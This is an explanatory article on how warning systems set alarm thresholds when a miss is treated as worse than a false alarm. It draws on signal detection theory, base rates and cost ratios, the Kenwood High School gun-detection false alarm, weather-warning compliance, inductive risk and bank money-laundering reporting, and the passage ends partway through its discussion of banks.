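# Warning systems that treat a missed threat as worse than a false alarm: thresholds, unreported anomalies and human monitoring

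## What does a warning system decide, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An automated warning system checks a stream of measurements for signs of something harmful and raises an alarm when the signs are strong enough. Examples include smoke detectors, hospital heart monitors, cockpit collision alerts, the satellites and radars that look for missile launches, and the software banks use to check payments for fraud. Few of these systems measure the harm itself. A smoke detector, for example, responds to particles in the air, which can come from burnt toast as well as from a dangerous fire. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the amount of evidence at which the alarm sounds. Unless the evidence is perfect, any threshold will produce some false alarms and miss some threats.

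### From a camera to the police

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from ordinary surveillance cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced it in 2023 and had it in all 165 of its schools by the following spring, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). On the evening of 20 October 2025, one of the county's cameras filmed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while he waited with friends for a ride home from football practice.

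The software picked out an object at Allen's hand and gave it a score, which was a 90 per cent probability of a firearm according to a lawsuit that Allen and three other students filed in November 2026. The score exceeded the threshold, so the image went to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who looked at it and forwarded it. The alert reached the school system at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Under the district's procedure, the cancellation should have ended the matter.

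But the district also sends alerts to other staff for their information. Fifteen people received this one, according to findings by Maryland's inspector general for education that were reported in The Banner, a local news outlet. One of them was the principal, who opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture but, by her own account, noticed the cancellation only after the police had left. At 7:17 she contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. According to the complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them. The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the school system says she did not know of it. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

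So the software made only the first of several decisions. The vendor's reviewers, the safety office and the principal each judged the same image again, and each could let the alarm through or stop it. The safety office judged it correctly within two minutes, but the institution as a whole still reached the wrong decision. An accuracy figure for "the system" therefore means little unless it specifies the stage at which accuracy is measured.

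### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Each decision in the chain has four possible outcomes: a hit (an alarm when the threat is real), a miss (no alarm when the threat is real), a false alarm (an alarm when there is no threat) and a correct silence (no alarm when there is no threat).

Kenwood was a false alarm. The same company's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a 17-year-old killed a fellow student in the cafeteria, and it raised no alarm. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the shooter did not brandish the gun in view of any camera running the detection software. For the school this was still a miss, but a lower threshold would not have prevented it, because the software had no image of the gun to score.

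Four quantities describe how often each outcome occurs. The hit rate is the share of real threats that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. The base rate is the share of all cases the system examines in which the threat is present. Predictive value is the share of alarms triggered by real threats. People often confuse the hit rate with predictive value, but the two can differ greatly.

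In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 100 are real threats, a base rate of 1 per cent. A warning system correctly classifies 95 per cent of the threats and 95 per cent of the harmless cases.

| | Threat present | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 hits | 495 false alarms | 590 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 9,405 correct silences | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, a predictive value of 16 per cent. This happens even though the system is working properly, because harmless cases are so much more common than threats that false alarms from 5 per cent of them outnumber real alarms from 95 per cent of threats. When the system gives no alarm, there is no threat in 9,405 of 9,410 cases.

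With $b$ for the base rate, $h$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}$$

This is easier to calculate using odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by $h/f$, which here is 95/5, or 19. The odds before the alarm were 1 to 99, so afterwards they are 19 to 99, and the threat is still probably absent. For half the alarms to be real, the multiplier would have to be 99, which at the same hit rate requires a false-alarm rate just under 1 per cent. If the threat occurs in one case in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the original system produces about 526 false alarms for every hit.

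*Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculated similar numbers for a real proposal, in which blood banks would test donations for signs of a biological attack. A test that correctly cleared 99.9 per cent of uninfected donations would still give 13,900 false alarms a year. The analysis expected only 3.7 true positives a year, even on the generous assumption of one attack every year.

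### Sensitivity

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on where the threshold lies, so neither on its own shows how good a detector is. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychophysics that most of this vocabulary comes from, separates the detector's sensitivity from the placement of its threshold. It treats the scores of harmless cases as one hump on a line and the scores of real threats as a second hump further to the right, with some overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the humps, in units of their spread. The threshold is a point on the line, and any score to the right of it sets off the alarm.

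Moving the threshold to the left catches more threats but also flags more harmless cases. Only better sensors or software push the humps apart. If both humps are bell curves of equal width, the system in the table has a d′ of about 3.3. Suppose its owners find five misses intolerable and lower the threshold until the hit rate reaches 99 per cent. The false-alarm rate then climbs from 5 to about 17 per cent. The system catches four more threats but raises more than 1,100 extra false alarms, and its predictive value drops below 6 per cent.

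Whether that was a good trade depends on how harmful each of the two errors is and on the base rate, from which decision theorists can calculate the best threshold. It doesn't depend on sensitivity, and a high d′ doesn't guarantee that an alarm is likely to be correct. The better of two alarm systems in the laboratory study *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* had a d′ of 2.6 and a predictive value of 90 per cent, but half of the products it inspected were faulty. If only 1 per cent were faulty, the same system with the same threshold would have a predictive value below 10 per cent.

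### What developers measure and what operators see

Shelley Cazares, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, wrote about this gap in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017), a paper for managers who buy threat detectors for the military and for homeland security. The paper describes an imaginary air cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, 100 of which hold explosives. The scanner finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 10,000 harmless items. A developer would be content with those figures, but the people who open the flagged items find explosives in 90 and none in the other 500.

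Developers have good reason to quote hit and false-alarm rates. Neither depends on the base rate, so developers can measure both on a test set with as many threats as they need, and buyers can use them to compare products. Predictive value depends on how common threats are where the detector is used, so it changes when the detector moves from an airport to a school.

Operators, by contrast, learn from experience how many alarms come to nothing, but they don't know how many harmless cases raised no alarm and may never hear of the threats the system missed. For this reason, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators form a more or less accurate picture of predictive value from experience, but not of the technical rates. Their picture of predictive value matters for compliance (acting when the alarm sounds),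 while how trustworthy silence is matters for reliance (holding off when it does not).

Both views appeared in Baltimore County. After the Kenwood incident, the superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, and Omnilert said that the system had operated as designed. Their claim was defensible by the developer's standard, since the software's job was to send doubtful objects to people for review. The inspector general's figures, as Matthews reports them, are closer to the operator's experience. Omnilert's monitoring stage filtered out 96 per cent of what the software flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that went on to the schools over two years required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same stream of flags, fewer than one flag in 2,500 led to a police call.

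The lawsuit turns the second figure into a claim that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives. This overstates the finding, because some of the alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish two kinds of collision warning in cars. A "false alarm" matches no threat and makes no sense to the driver, while an "unnecessary" alarm occurs when the algorithm classifies a situation as hazardous and the driver does not. An alert for a replica pistol is closer to the second kind. It counts as a false alarm if the threat is defined as a gun and as a hit if the threat is defined as anything that looks like one, so a vendor and a plaintiff can both count the same alerts correctly and still disagree about how many were false.

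A false-alarm rate in the strict sense may not exist for such cameras. Cazares points out that a detector working on a continuous stream has no natural unit for counting the times it was right not to report a gun, such as during an hour of empty corridor. The usual substitute is the number of false alarms per day or per mile. Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, put the county's figure at 12 a day in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. His figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, but it fits with the "thousands" of alerts that The Banner reports since 2023. Spread over the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's count, it comes to one false alarm per camera in a little over two years. That could be a good rate for a single camera, but the safety office would still have 12 false alarms to clear every day.

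### The false-negative doctrine

Omnilert defended its design in a statement to WMAR-2 News. The system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, the company said, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". Rules of this form recur in very different institutions, and they need a name. False-negative doctrine is a label of convenience, not an established term of the literature, for a written or tacit rule that a miss is worse than a false alarm and that thresholds and duties must reflect this. (A false negative is another name for a miss.)

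The nearest established idea is the "smoke detector principle" in evolutionary psychiatry. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* gives the standard example of an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be sure it is a lion. Fleeing uses some calories and interrupts the animal's meal, but staying may get it killed, so a panic response that is usually mistaken can still benefit it.

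An impala suffers the consequences of its own false alarms, but at Kenwood the company and the school system chose the arrangement and four teenagers were harmed by the error. The doctrine also calls a missed gun the "worst possible outcome" without specifying how much worse it is than handcuffing a student over a false alarm, so it cannot be used to set a threshold. Read literally, it would justify an alarm for every object in every frame.

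### Two kinds of anomaly

A doctrine of this kind usually applies to people as well as thresholds, since people are expected to report whatever looks wrong. An anomaly here is a sign that the monitored process, or the warning system itself, is not behaving as expected. For example, an object at a student's hip is a sign of a possible threat. If a camera's gun detection has not been switched on, the warning system itself is faulty, and staff could notice this even when no gun is present.

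Both kinds of sign matter for misses. Undark reports that since the Antioch shooting, Omnilert has recommended that schools enable detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* reports that a student who survived the attack alleges in a lawsuit that the company knew, or should have known, that camera placement, angle and lighting could defeat the software. The claim is unproven, but if it is true, somebody could have acted on that knowledge before any shooter appeared. At Kenwood the fault was in the display. The inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could lead a user to overlook the cancellation message.

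Once someone has checked a false alarm, it is no longer evidence about the threat, but it is still evidence about the detector. At Los Angeles International Airport in 2006, a radar system that supports air traffic controllers issued a false alarm, and the controllers responded by turning off its audible alert. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet. Cazares, who retells this case from press reports, also describes two cases from 1987. On an American warship off Bahrain, somebody had switched off the audible alarm of the radar-warning equipment because the beeping bothered him. The operator was looking away when the visual warning of an Iraqi jet appeared, and the attack killed 37 sailors. Near Baltimore, an Amtrak train crashed, killing 15 people, and investigators found tape wrapped around the warning whistle in the locomotive cab. In November 2026, TechSpot's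 *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that a school had also switched off its detector after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns.

All of these are cases of suppression, which covers dismissing an anomaly, switching off the alarm that shows it, and not reporting it. They are puzzling because they happen in the institutions that most want to catch everything. Locomotives are fitted with warning whistles because missing a signal matters. Irritation with false alarms partly explains the tape on the whistle, but it does not explain why anyone would stay silent about a faulty detector, when reporting it might have been the quickest way to stop the noise.

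## Where should the threshold go when a miss costs more than a false alarm?

The threshold can be calculated from how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The alarm should sound when the expected loss from staying silent is greater than the expected loss from sounding it. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in estimating that ratio and accounting for what the calculation leaves out.

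### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the threat is present, given everything the system has measured. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of a miss and $C_{\text{FA}}$ the cost of a false alarm. An alarm turns out to be false with probability $1-p$, so sounding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FA}}$. Silence has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

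$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{FA}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the system should sound when the probability of a threat is above 50 per cent. If a miss is 10 times as bad, it should sound at any probability above 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent, and if a miss is 100 times as bad, at any probability above 1 in 101. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) derives this rule for systems that predict collisions between vehicles. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses it to decide which warnings of computer intrusions an analyst should investigate.

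If the threshold is a 9.1 per cent chance of a threat, an alarm that only just clears it is false ten times out of eleven, but sounding it is still the right decision. A large share of false alarms therefore does not prove that the threshold is wrong.

Meteorologists use a slightly different formula for the threshold, called the cost-loss ratio, which divides the cost of protection by the loss it would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates it with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to the hillside, protection costs $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10 per cent likely (60 divided by 600), and as many as 90 per cent of his cries could then be false.

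The villagers in this version pay the $60 even when the wolf is real, so a miss costs them $540 more than a hit. That is nine times the cost of a false alarm, so the first formula also gives 10 per cent. The two versions agree as long as $C_{\text{miss}}$ means the difference in cost between missing a threat and catching it.

The difference in cost between a miss and a hit can be much smaller than the harm itself. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, cite a 1991 estimate for lead poisoning in which a missed case cost $6,159 and a detected case $4,361, so a miss added $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct negative $63, so a false alarm added $105. The ratio of the added costs is about 17 to 1, which puts the threshold at 5.5 per cent. Using the full costs of a miss and a false alarm instead would have given a ratio of 37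 to 1. If a warning doesn't help anyone act against a threat, a miss is no worse than a hit, and the severity of the threat doesn't justify a low threshold.

The same weighing can raise a threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious lung lesion. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty about the lesion before starting chemotherapy.

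### Adding the base rate

A detector produces a score, and the same score means different things where threats are common and where they are rare. To get from the score to $p$, one needs its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a real threat produces that score than a harmless case does. On the picture of two humps, it is the height of the threat hump divided by the height of the harmless hump at that point. Before the measurement the odds of a threat are $b$ to $1-b$, where $b$ is the base rate, and the likelihood ratio multiplies them. The alarm should sound when

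$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, measure thresholds as likelihood ratios. They plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold. They write that thresholds in practice run from about 5 (relatively strict) to about 1/5 (lenient).

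The base rate can move the threshold across that whole range even when the cost ratio stays the same. Kaivanto and Steel take a cost ratio of 400 to 1 for tuberculosis, elicited from physicians in a 1971 study, and apply it to a hypothetical test with a d′ of 1. At a prevalence of 5 in 10,000, their figure for the United States, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 5 for the test to flag someone. The test then flags 1.6 per cent of healthy people and 14 per cent of sick people. At 87 in 10,000, the figure for Lusaka province in Zambia, the threshold drops to 0.28, and the test flags 78 per cent of healthy people and 96 per cent of sick people.

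Kaivanto and Steel point out that even when a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, a strict standard of evidence may be right if nearly all cases are harmless. The greater harm of a miss is therefore not enough by itself to justify accepting weaker evidence, although this is a common argument for precaution.

It also means that a score that looks like a probability may not be one. Suppose a gun detector was trained on pictures, half of which showed a gun, and its scores are accurate for that mix. The odds in the training set were even, so a score of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. On cameras where 1 object in 1,000 is a gun, the same score means a probability of about 0.9 per cent. Chowdhury and Tanvir correct for such mismatches by recalibrating scores before they apply the cost rule. This greatly reduced the total cost of errors in their simulations,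 but they measured that cost with the same 10-to-1 ratio they had used to set the threshold, so some of the reduction came from the choice of measure.

### A worked example

Take a detector with a d′ of 3, two bell curves of equal width, and a base rate of 1 in 1,000. For such curves Kaivanto and Steel give the best cut-off as a formula. Measured from the centre of the harmless hump, in units of its spread, it is

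$$x^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\right)$$

The first term is the point halfway between the humps, and the second term shifts the cut-off from there. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the expression in brackets is 999/100, or about 10. Its logarithm is 2.3, a third of that is 0.77, and the cut-off is 1.5 + 0.77 = 2.27. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the expression in brackets is about 0.1 and the cut-off is 1.5 − 0.77 = 0.73.

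| In one million cases, 1,000 of them threats | Miss 100 times as bad | Miss 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Likelihood-ratio threshold | 9.99 | 0.10 |
| Hit rate | 76.8% | 98.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.2% | 23.2% |
| Hits | 768 | 988 |
| False alarms | about 11,700 | about 231,800 |
| Predictive value | 6.2% | 0.4% |

Moving the threshold catches 220 more threats but adds about 220,000 false alarms, an average of 1,000 per additional threat. The number rises from about 100 for each of the first additional threats to about 10,000 for each of the last, because the best threshold is the point at which catching one more threat adds exactly as many false alarms as the owner thinks it is worth.

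In the right-hand column, the probability threshold of 0.01 per cent is lower than the base rate of 0.1 per cent, so every case is suspicious enough for an alarm before anyone has measured anything. The detector can then only identify cases that are safe enough to leave alone. It sounds unless the evidence favours a harmless explanation by a factor of more than ten. The same was true of the lead-poisoning figures, where the threshold was 5.5 per cent and the nationwide prevalence at the time was 12 per cent.

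A d′ of 3 is generous. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, a report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, Scurich, John and Burns put commonly used diagnostic tests between 1 and 2 and tornado forecasts at 1. With a d′ of 1 and the same base rate, the threshold for a 100-to-1 cost ratio catches fewer than 4 per cent of threats, while the threshold for a 10,000-to-1 ratio raises a false alarm for 96 per cent of harmless cases. With a detector that weak, the decision to raise an alarm depends almost entirely on the base rate and the cost ratio rather than on the measurement.

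### Reading the cost ratio back from a threshold

Institutions often cannot or will not say how much worse they think a miss is than a false alarm, but it can be calculated from their thresholds. A probability threshold of $t$ implies that a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm. Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography, in which radiologists might order further tests when the probability of cancer exceeds 5 per cent, or might lower the threshold to 2 per cent. These thresholds imply that a missed cancer is 19 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm, respectively. In their example, lowering the threshold raises the hit rate from 80 to 95 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 20 to 50 per cent. If 100 of 2,000 women examined had cancer, the lower threshold would find 15 more cancers and produce 570 more false alarms. That is 38 more false alarms for each additional cancer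 found, which lies between 19 and 49, as expected.

Often only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are available. With bell curves of equal width, the two rates fix the likelihood ratio at the threshold:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = e^{(z_f^2 - z_h^2)/2}, \qquad \frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{FA}}} = \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{1}{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

Here $z_h$ and $z_f$ are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate converted into standard deviations of a bell curve. In the earlier table of 10,000 cases, the threshold lay where the humps cross, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and, at a base rate of 1 per cent, the implied cost ratio was 99 to 1. Raising the hit rate to 99 per cent cut the likelihood ratio to about 0.11 and raised the implied cost ratio to roughly 930 to 1. Owners who did that implicitly valued catching the last threat as much as avoiding roughly 930 false alarms.

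Herzog (2016), in the conference abstract *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, estimated a "benefits–harms ratio" for real decision makers by comparing each person's threshold with the one that would minimise the total number of errors. In published data on 28 emergency physicians who sorted trauma patients, the ratio ranged from 16 to 45 for the middle 90 per cent. If the ratio is benefits divided by harms, as its name suggests, a physician with a ratio of 45 would act when the probability of severe injury reached about 2 per cent, while one with a ratio of 16 would wait until it was nearly 6 per cent, so the two would treat a patient at 4 per cent differently.

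These ratios can misstate how decision-makers weigh misses against false alarms. A physician who overestimates how common severe injuries are will act early, which will look like a strong aversion to misses in the calculation. Differences in skill can also look like differences in values when only errors are counted. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* criticises the usual trauma care statistics on this point, because they count patients wrongly kept and wrongly transferred but do not measure a doctor's ability to distinguish injuries separately from the doctor's readiness to transfer. Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, make the same separation for whole organisations in the US child welfare system. Kaivanto and Steel regard an implied ratio as a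 set of values that would justify the threshold, not necessarily the values that led anyone to choose it.

Many sciences conventionally accept a result at the 5 per cent significance level, which fixes the false-alarm rate without accounting for costs. For a test with a d′ of 2, the likelihood ratio at that threshold is 3.63. If false hypotheses outnumber true ones by 2 to 1, the threshold implies that a false alarm is nearly twice as bad as a miss. At 10 to 1, it implies that a miss is nearly three times as bad as a false alarm. Which error the threshold treats as worse therefore depends on the base rate of true hypotheses, which researchers rarely know.

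People often fix an error rate to avoid stating how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and this can produce many false alarms. Scurich and colleagues consider a risk score used to choose which airline passengers go to a faster security lane. Suppose the agency lets at most 1 per cent of the riskier passengers into that lane. If the score separates the two groups with a d′ of 1, about 90 per cent of the low-risk passengers must stay in the ordinary queue. With a d′ of 2, about 62 per cent must. By choosing 1 per cent, the agency also decides how much inconvenience to accept for each risky passenger it keeps out of the lane.

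### Where the rule strains

If a miss is infinitely worse than a false alarm, the threshold falls to zero and the system should sound whenever a threat is possible. The detector is then pointless, because no measurement could justify silence. An institution that calls misses unacceptable but still operates a threshold has accepted some misses. It is treating a miss as only finitely worse than a false alarm, and an outsider who knew the error rates and the base rate could estimate how much worse.

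Very high but finite cost ratios are hard to use in practice because they require very accurate probabilities. Motro and colleagues show that an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the estimated probability can add up to $\varepsilon\,(C_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{FA}})$ to the expected cost of a case. At a ratio of 10 to 1, an error of one percentage point adds at most about a tenth of the cost of a false alarm. At 10,000 to 1, the same error can add the cost of about 100 false alarms, for example when the true probability is 1 per cent and the system estimates zero. For a rare threat with few past cases, nobody can check the estimates precisely enough to rule out such errors.

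The rule also assigns every false alarm the same cost, whether it is the first of the day or the thousandth. But once the people investigating alarms are fully occupied, each further false alarm takes time away from a real one. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, start from this limit on how many alarms people can investigate. In the computer network they studied, about 2,500 detectors, each with its own changing model of normal traffic, produced some two million scores in five hours. A slightly wrong threshold could generate tens of thousands of alerts an hour, and nobody could tune 2,500 thresholds by hand.

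They convert every score into a p-value, the probability that normal traffic would produce an event at least as unlikely as this one. If the models are right, raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below $\beta$ will flag, on average, at most a fraction $\beta$ of all events. An operator who can handle 100 alerts from two million events sets $\beta$ at 1 in 20,000. The cap applies to the expected number of alerts, so a real burst of strange events can still raise more than 100. The alert count also serves as a check on the detector, because if alerts keep exceeding the cap, the models no longer describe normal traffic and need refitting.

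A cap of this kind implies a judgement about how bad a miss is, even if nobody considered that when setting it. Suppose the staff in the worked example can investigate 2,000 alarms per million cases. The cut-off then has to rise to 2.97, where the system catches 51 per cent of the threats and the implied cost ratio is about 12 to 1. The managers may believe that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but under this staffing budget they are acting as if it were 12 times as bad. The low ratio is also an argument for hiring, because at that cut-off roughly 13 more investigations would catch one more threat.

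A further assumption is that the threat doesn't react to the threshold. According to Scurich and colleagues, the US Transportation Security Administration selects passengers for expedited screening partly at random so that an attacker can't count on getting it. Passengers whose scores indicate lower risk have better odds, but the randomness makes the sorting less accurate. In their calculations for a d′ of 2, a moderate amount of randomness nearly doubled the expected number of errors per passenger, from 0.16 to 0.30, with misses and false alarms counted equally. They leave open whether deterrence justifies the additional errors.

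### When people stop responding

The cost rule assumes that everyone acts on the alarm. Roulston and Smith asked what happens to the best threshold if people respond less often as the share of false warnings rises, which is the cry-wolf effect. How strong this effect is outside models is an empirical question. In their model, a forecaster warns whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds a threshold $p_w$. A share $q$ of the public pays for protection, and the rest go unprotected.

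The simple version has three assumptions. The forecast probabilities are accurate, all probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent occur equally often, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold, $q = p_w$, so that a forecaster who warns at 10 per cent persuades 10 per cent of the public. If protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the share of all losses that warnings prevent is

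$$q\,(1 - p_w^2) = p_w\,(1 - p_w^2)$$

The share of losses prevented is largest at $p_w = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58 per cent, even though the cost-loss ratio on its own would put the threshold near zero. A threshold of 10 per cent prevents only 10 per cent of the losses, because hardly anyone listens. At 90 per cent people do listen, but so few warnings go out that they prevent only 17 per cent. The best threshold prevents 38 per cent, so the public's distrust still leads to large losses even when the forecaster allows for it. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60 per cent for early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the ordinary rule but might be justified by imperfect compliance.

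The match with 58 per cent is weaker support than it seems, because it depends on all probabilities being equally common. The event would then happen half the time, and severe weather is rarer than that. In a second version, Roulston and Smith made high probabilities rarer and let the public's intolerance of false alarms vary, with $q = p_w^{\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0$ everyone always complies, and higher values mean less patience. With a cost-loss ratio of 1 per cent, raising the threshold helped most when high probabilities were still common and the public was only slightly impatient ($\lambda$ about 0.2). The best threshold was then about 30 per cent and reduced expected costs by more than half. For rare events and an impatient public, raising the threshold saved less than 5 per cent, because such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which almost never occur.

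The model therefore helps least with rare catastrophes, where institutions most often treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. It may also overestimate how many people would respond to warnings of them. In the second version, compliance depends only on the threshold. But when high probabilities are rare, a larger share of the warnings issued at any given threshold is false, and people who keep count of false alarms would respond less than the model assumes. According to the paper, the link between threshold and compliance is poorly understood and may depend on people's recent experience and on what their neighbours do.

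Only a qualitative point about unlimited costs still holds. In the ordinary model, people for whom protection is free always take it. In this one, nobody takes it if the forecaster warns all the time, so a system that always sounds may protect no one, even though it counts as catching every threat.

Roulston and Smith think forecasters should publish probabilities and let users decide whether to act, rather than quietly raise their thresholds, because anyone who issues a warning without a probability has already assumed what other people stand to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

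### Whose costs, and who decides?

Philosophers of science have argued about the same issue for decades under the name of inductive risk. Kaivanto and Steel trace the classic version to Richard Rudner in 1953. Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one must judge how much certainty is enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, they should demand more evidence that a drug is free of lethal levels of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The seriousness of a mistake is partly a moral question, so accepting a hypothesis involves a moral judgement.

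Isaac Levi replied that scientists should set their standards by scientific values alone, such as simplicity and explanatory scope. That may suit pure research, but it is little help to someone designing an alarm that sends police officers or doctors to somebody. Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need not accept or reject anything and can simply report probabilities. This is close to what Roulston and Smith recommend, and it works well for weather forecasts, because a farmer and an airline can each apply their own cost-loss ratio. It works less well for a cockpit alert, which has to sound or stay silent within seconds. Even when a system reports a probability, someone still has to decide how to act on it, and that person then makes the value judgement.

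Reporting probabilities also doesn't keep values out of the earlier stages. Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to how scientists classify individual pieces of data, such as when they decide whether a borderline tumour counts as malignant. Similarly, whoever labels a warning system's training images has to decide whether a replica pistol is a threat or a harmless object, and that choice changes what the system later treats as suspicious.

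If the argument is right, engineers can measure d′ and statisticians can estimate the base rate, but neither skill qualifies them to choose the cost ratio. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment" and warn that the assumptions implicit in current aviation security may not be acceptable to everyone affected. Kaivanto and Steel write that a medical threshold might reflect the costs to any of several parties, including the patient, doctor, hospital, insurer and national health system. The wrong costs can easily be included. When the author of the 1971 tuberculosis study asked physicians what a correct diagnosis was worth, the categories included the physician's self-esteem, reputation with colleagues and professional fee, as well as the welfare of the patient and society.

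Averaging the harm from errors can also hide who suffers it. Tuberculosis was 15 times as frequent in the prisons of Rio de Janeiro state as in its general population, according to a study that Kaivanto and Steel cite. If doctors apply the general population's threshold to prisoners, they demand more evidence than the prisoners' base rate warrants and miss more of their cases. Kaivanto and Steel write that this can be interpreted as placing a lower value on prisoners' lives, even if nobody intended it. The harm from false alarms can also fall unevenly. At Kenwood, students bore the consequences of an arrangement that others had chosen. The person at the console may weigh the two errors differently again, based on which is more likely to get them blamed.

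The cost ratio is a judgement about what some people should endure for the safety of others, so a body that answers to both groups, such as an elected school board or a regulator, has the strongest claim to set it. That body would need the ratio stated in terms it can vote on, such as "the schools will accept 1,000 false alarms, some of which will end with police stopping a student, to catch one more gun". Parents who thought the figure too high or too low could then object before the cameras went on.

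## How do institutions set thresholds in practice, and what makes them change?

The cost rule includes everyone's losses, but the people who set thresholds also face losses of their own, such as fines, lawsuits and public blame. If they are held responsible for misses but not for false alarms, they have a reason to raise more alarms than they would under the rule. Banks are a well-studied example. The law requires them to report customers they suspect of money laundering, and regulators fine them when they fail to.

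### Fines for unreported money laundering

US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, a rule that launderers get round by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. Since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they consider suspicious. The authorities left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not work around it. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, which passes them to investigators.

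*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Előd Takáts, 2006) formally models a bank in this position. Authorities had recently fined AmSouth Bank $50 million, Riggs Bank $25 million and Arab Bank $24 million for failing to file reports. They did not fine banks for reporting innocent customers, one of whom was Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

The model follows a single transfer. The bank can pay to monitor it, and then receives a signal, high or low, that is usually but not always correct. Filing a report costs the bank $c$. The government sees whether there is a report but not the signal behind it, and decides how hard to investigate. Let $I_0$ be the probability that it discovers the truth about an unreported transfer. If it discovers laundering there, the bank pays a fine $F$. A bank that thinks a transfer is laundering with probability $p$ therefore reports it when

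$$p\,I_0\,F > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{I_0 F}$$

This resembles the cost rule, but it includes only the bank's own costs. It leaves out the trouble that a report causes an innocent customer and the time that investigators waste on it. A heavier fine lowers the bank's threshold, and if the fine is heavy enough, even a transfer with a low signal exceeds the threshold and the bank reports everything.

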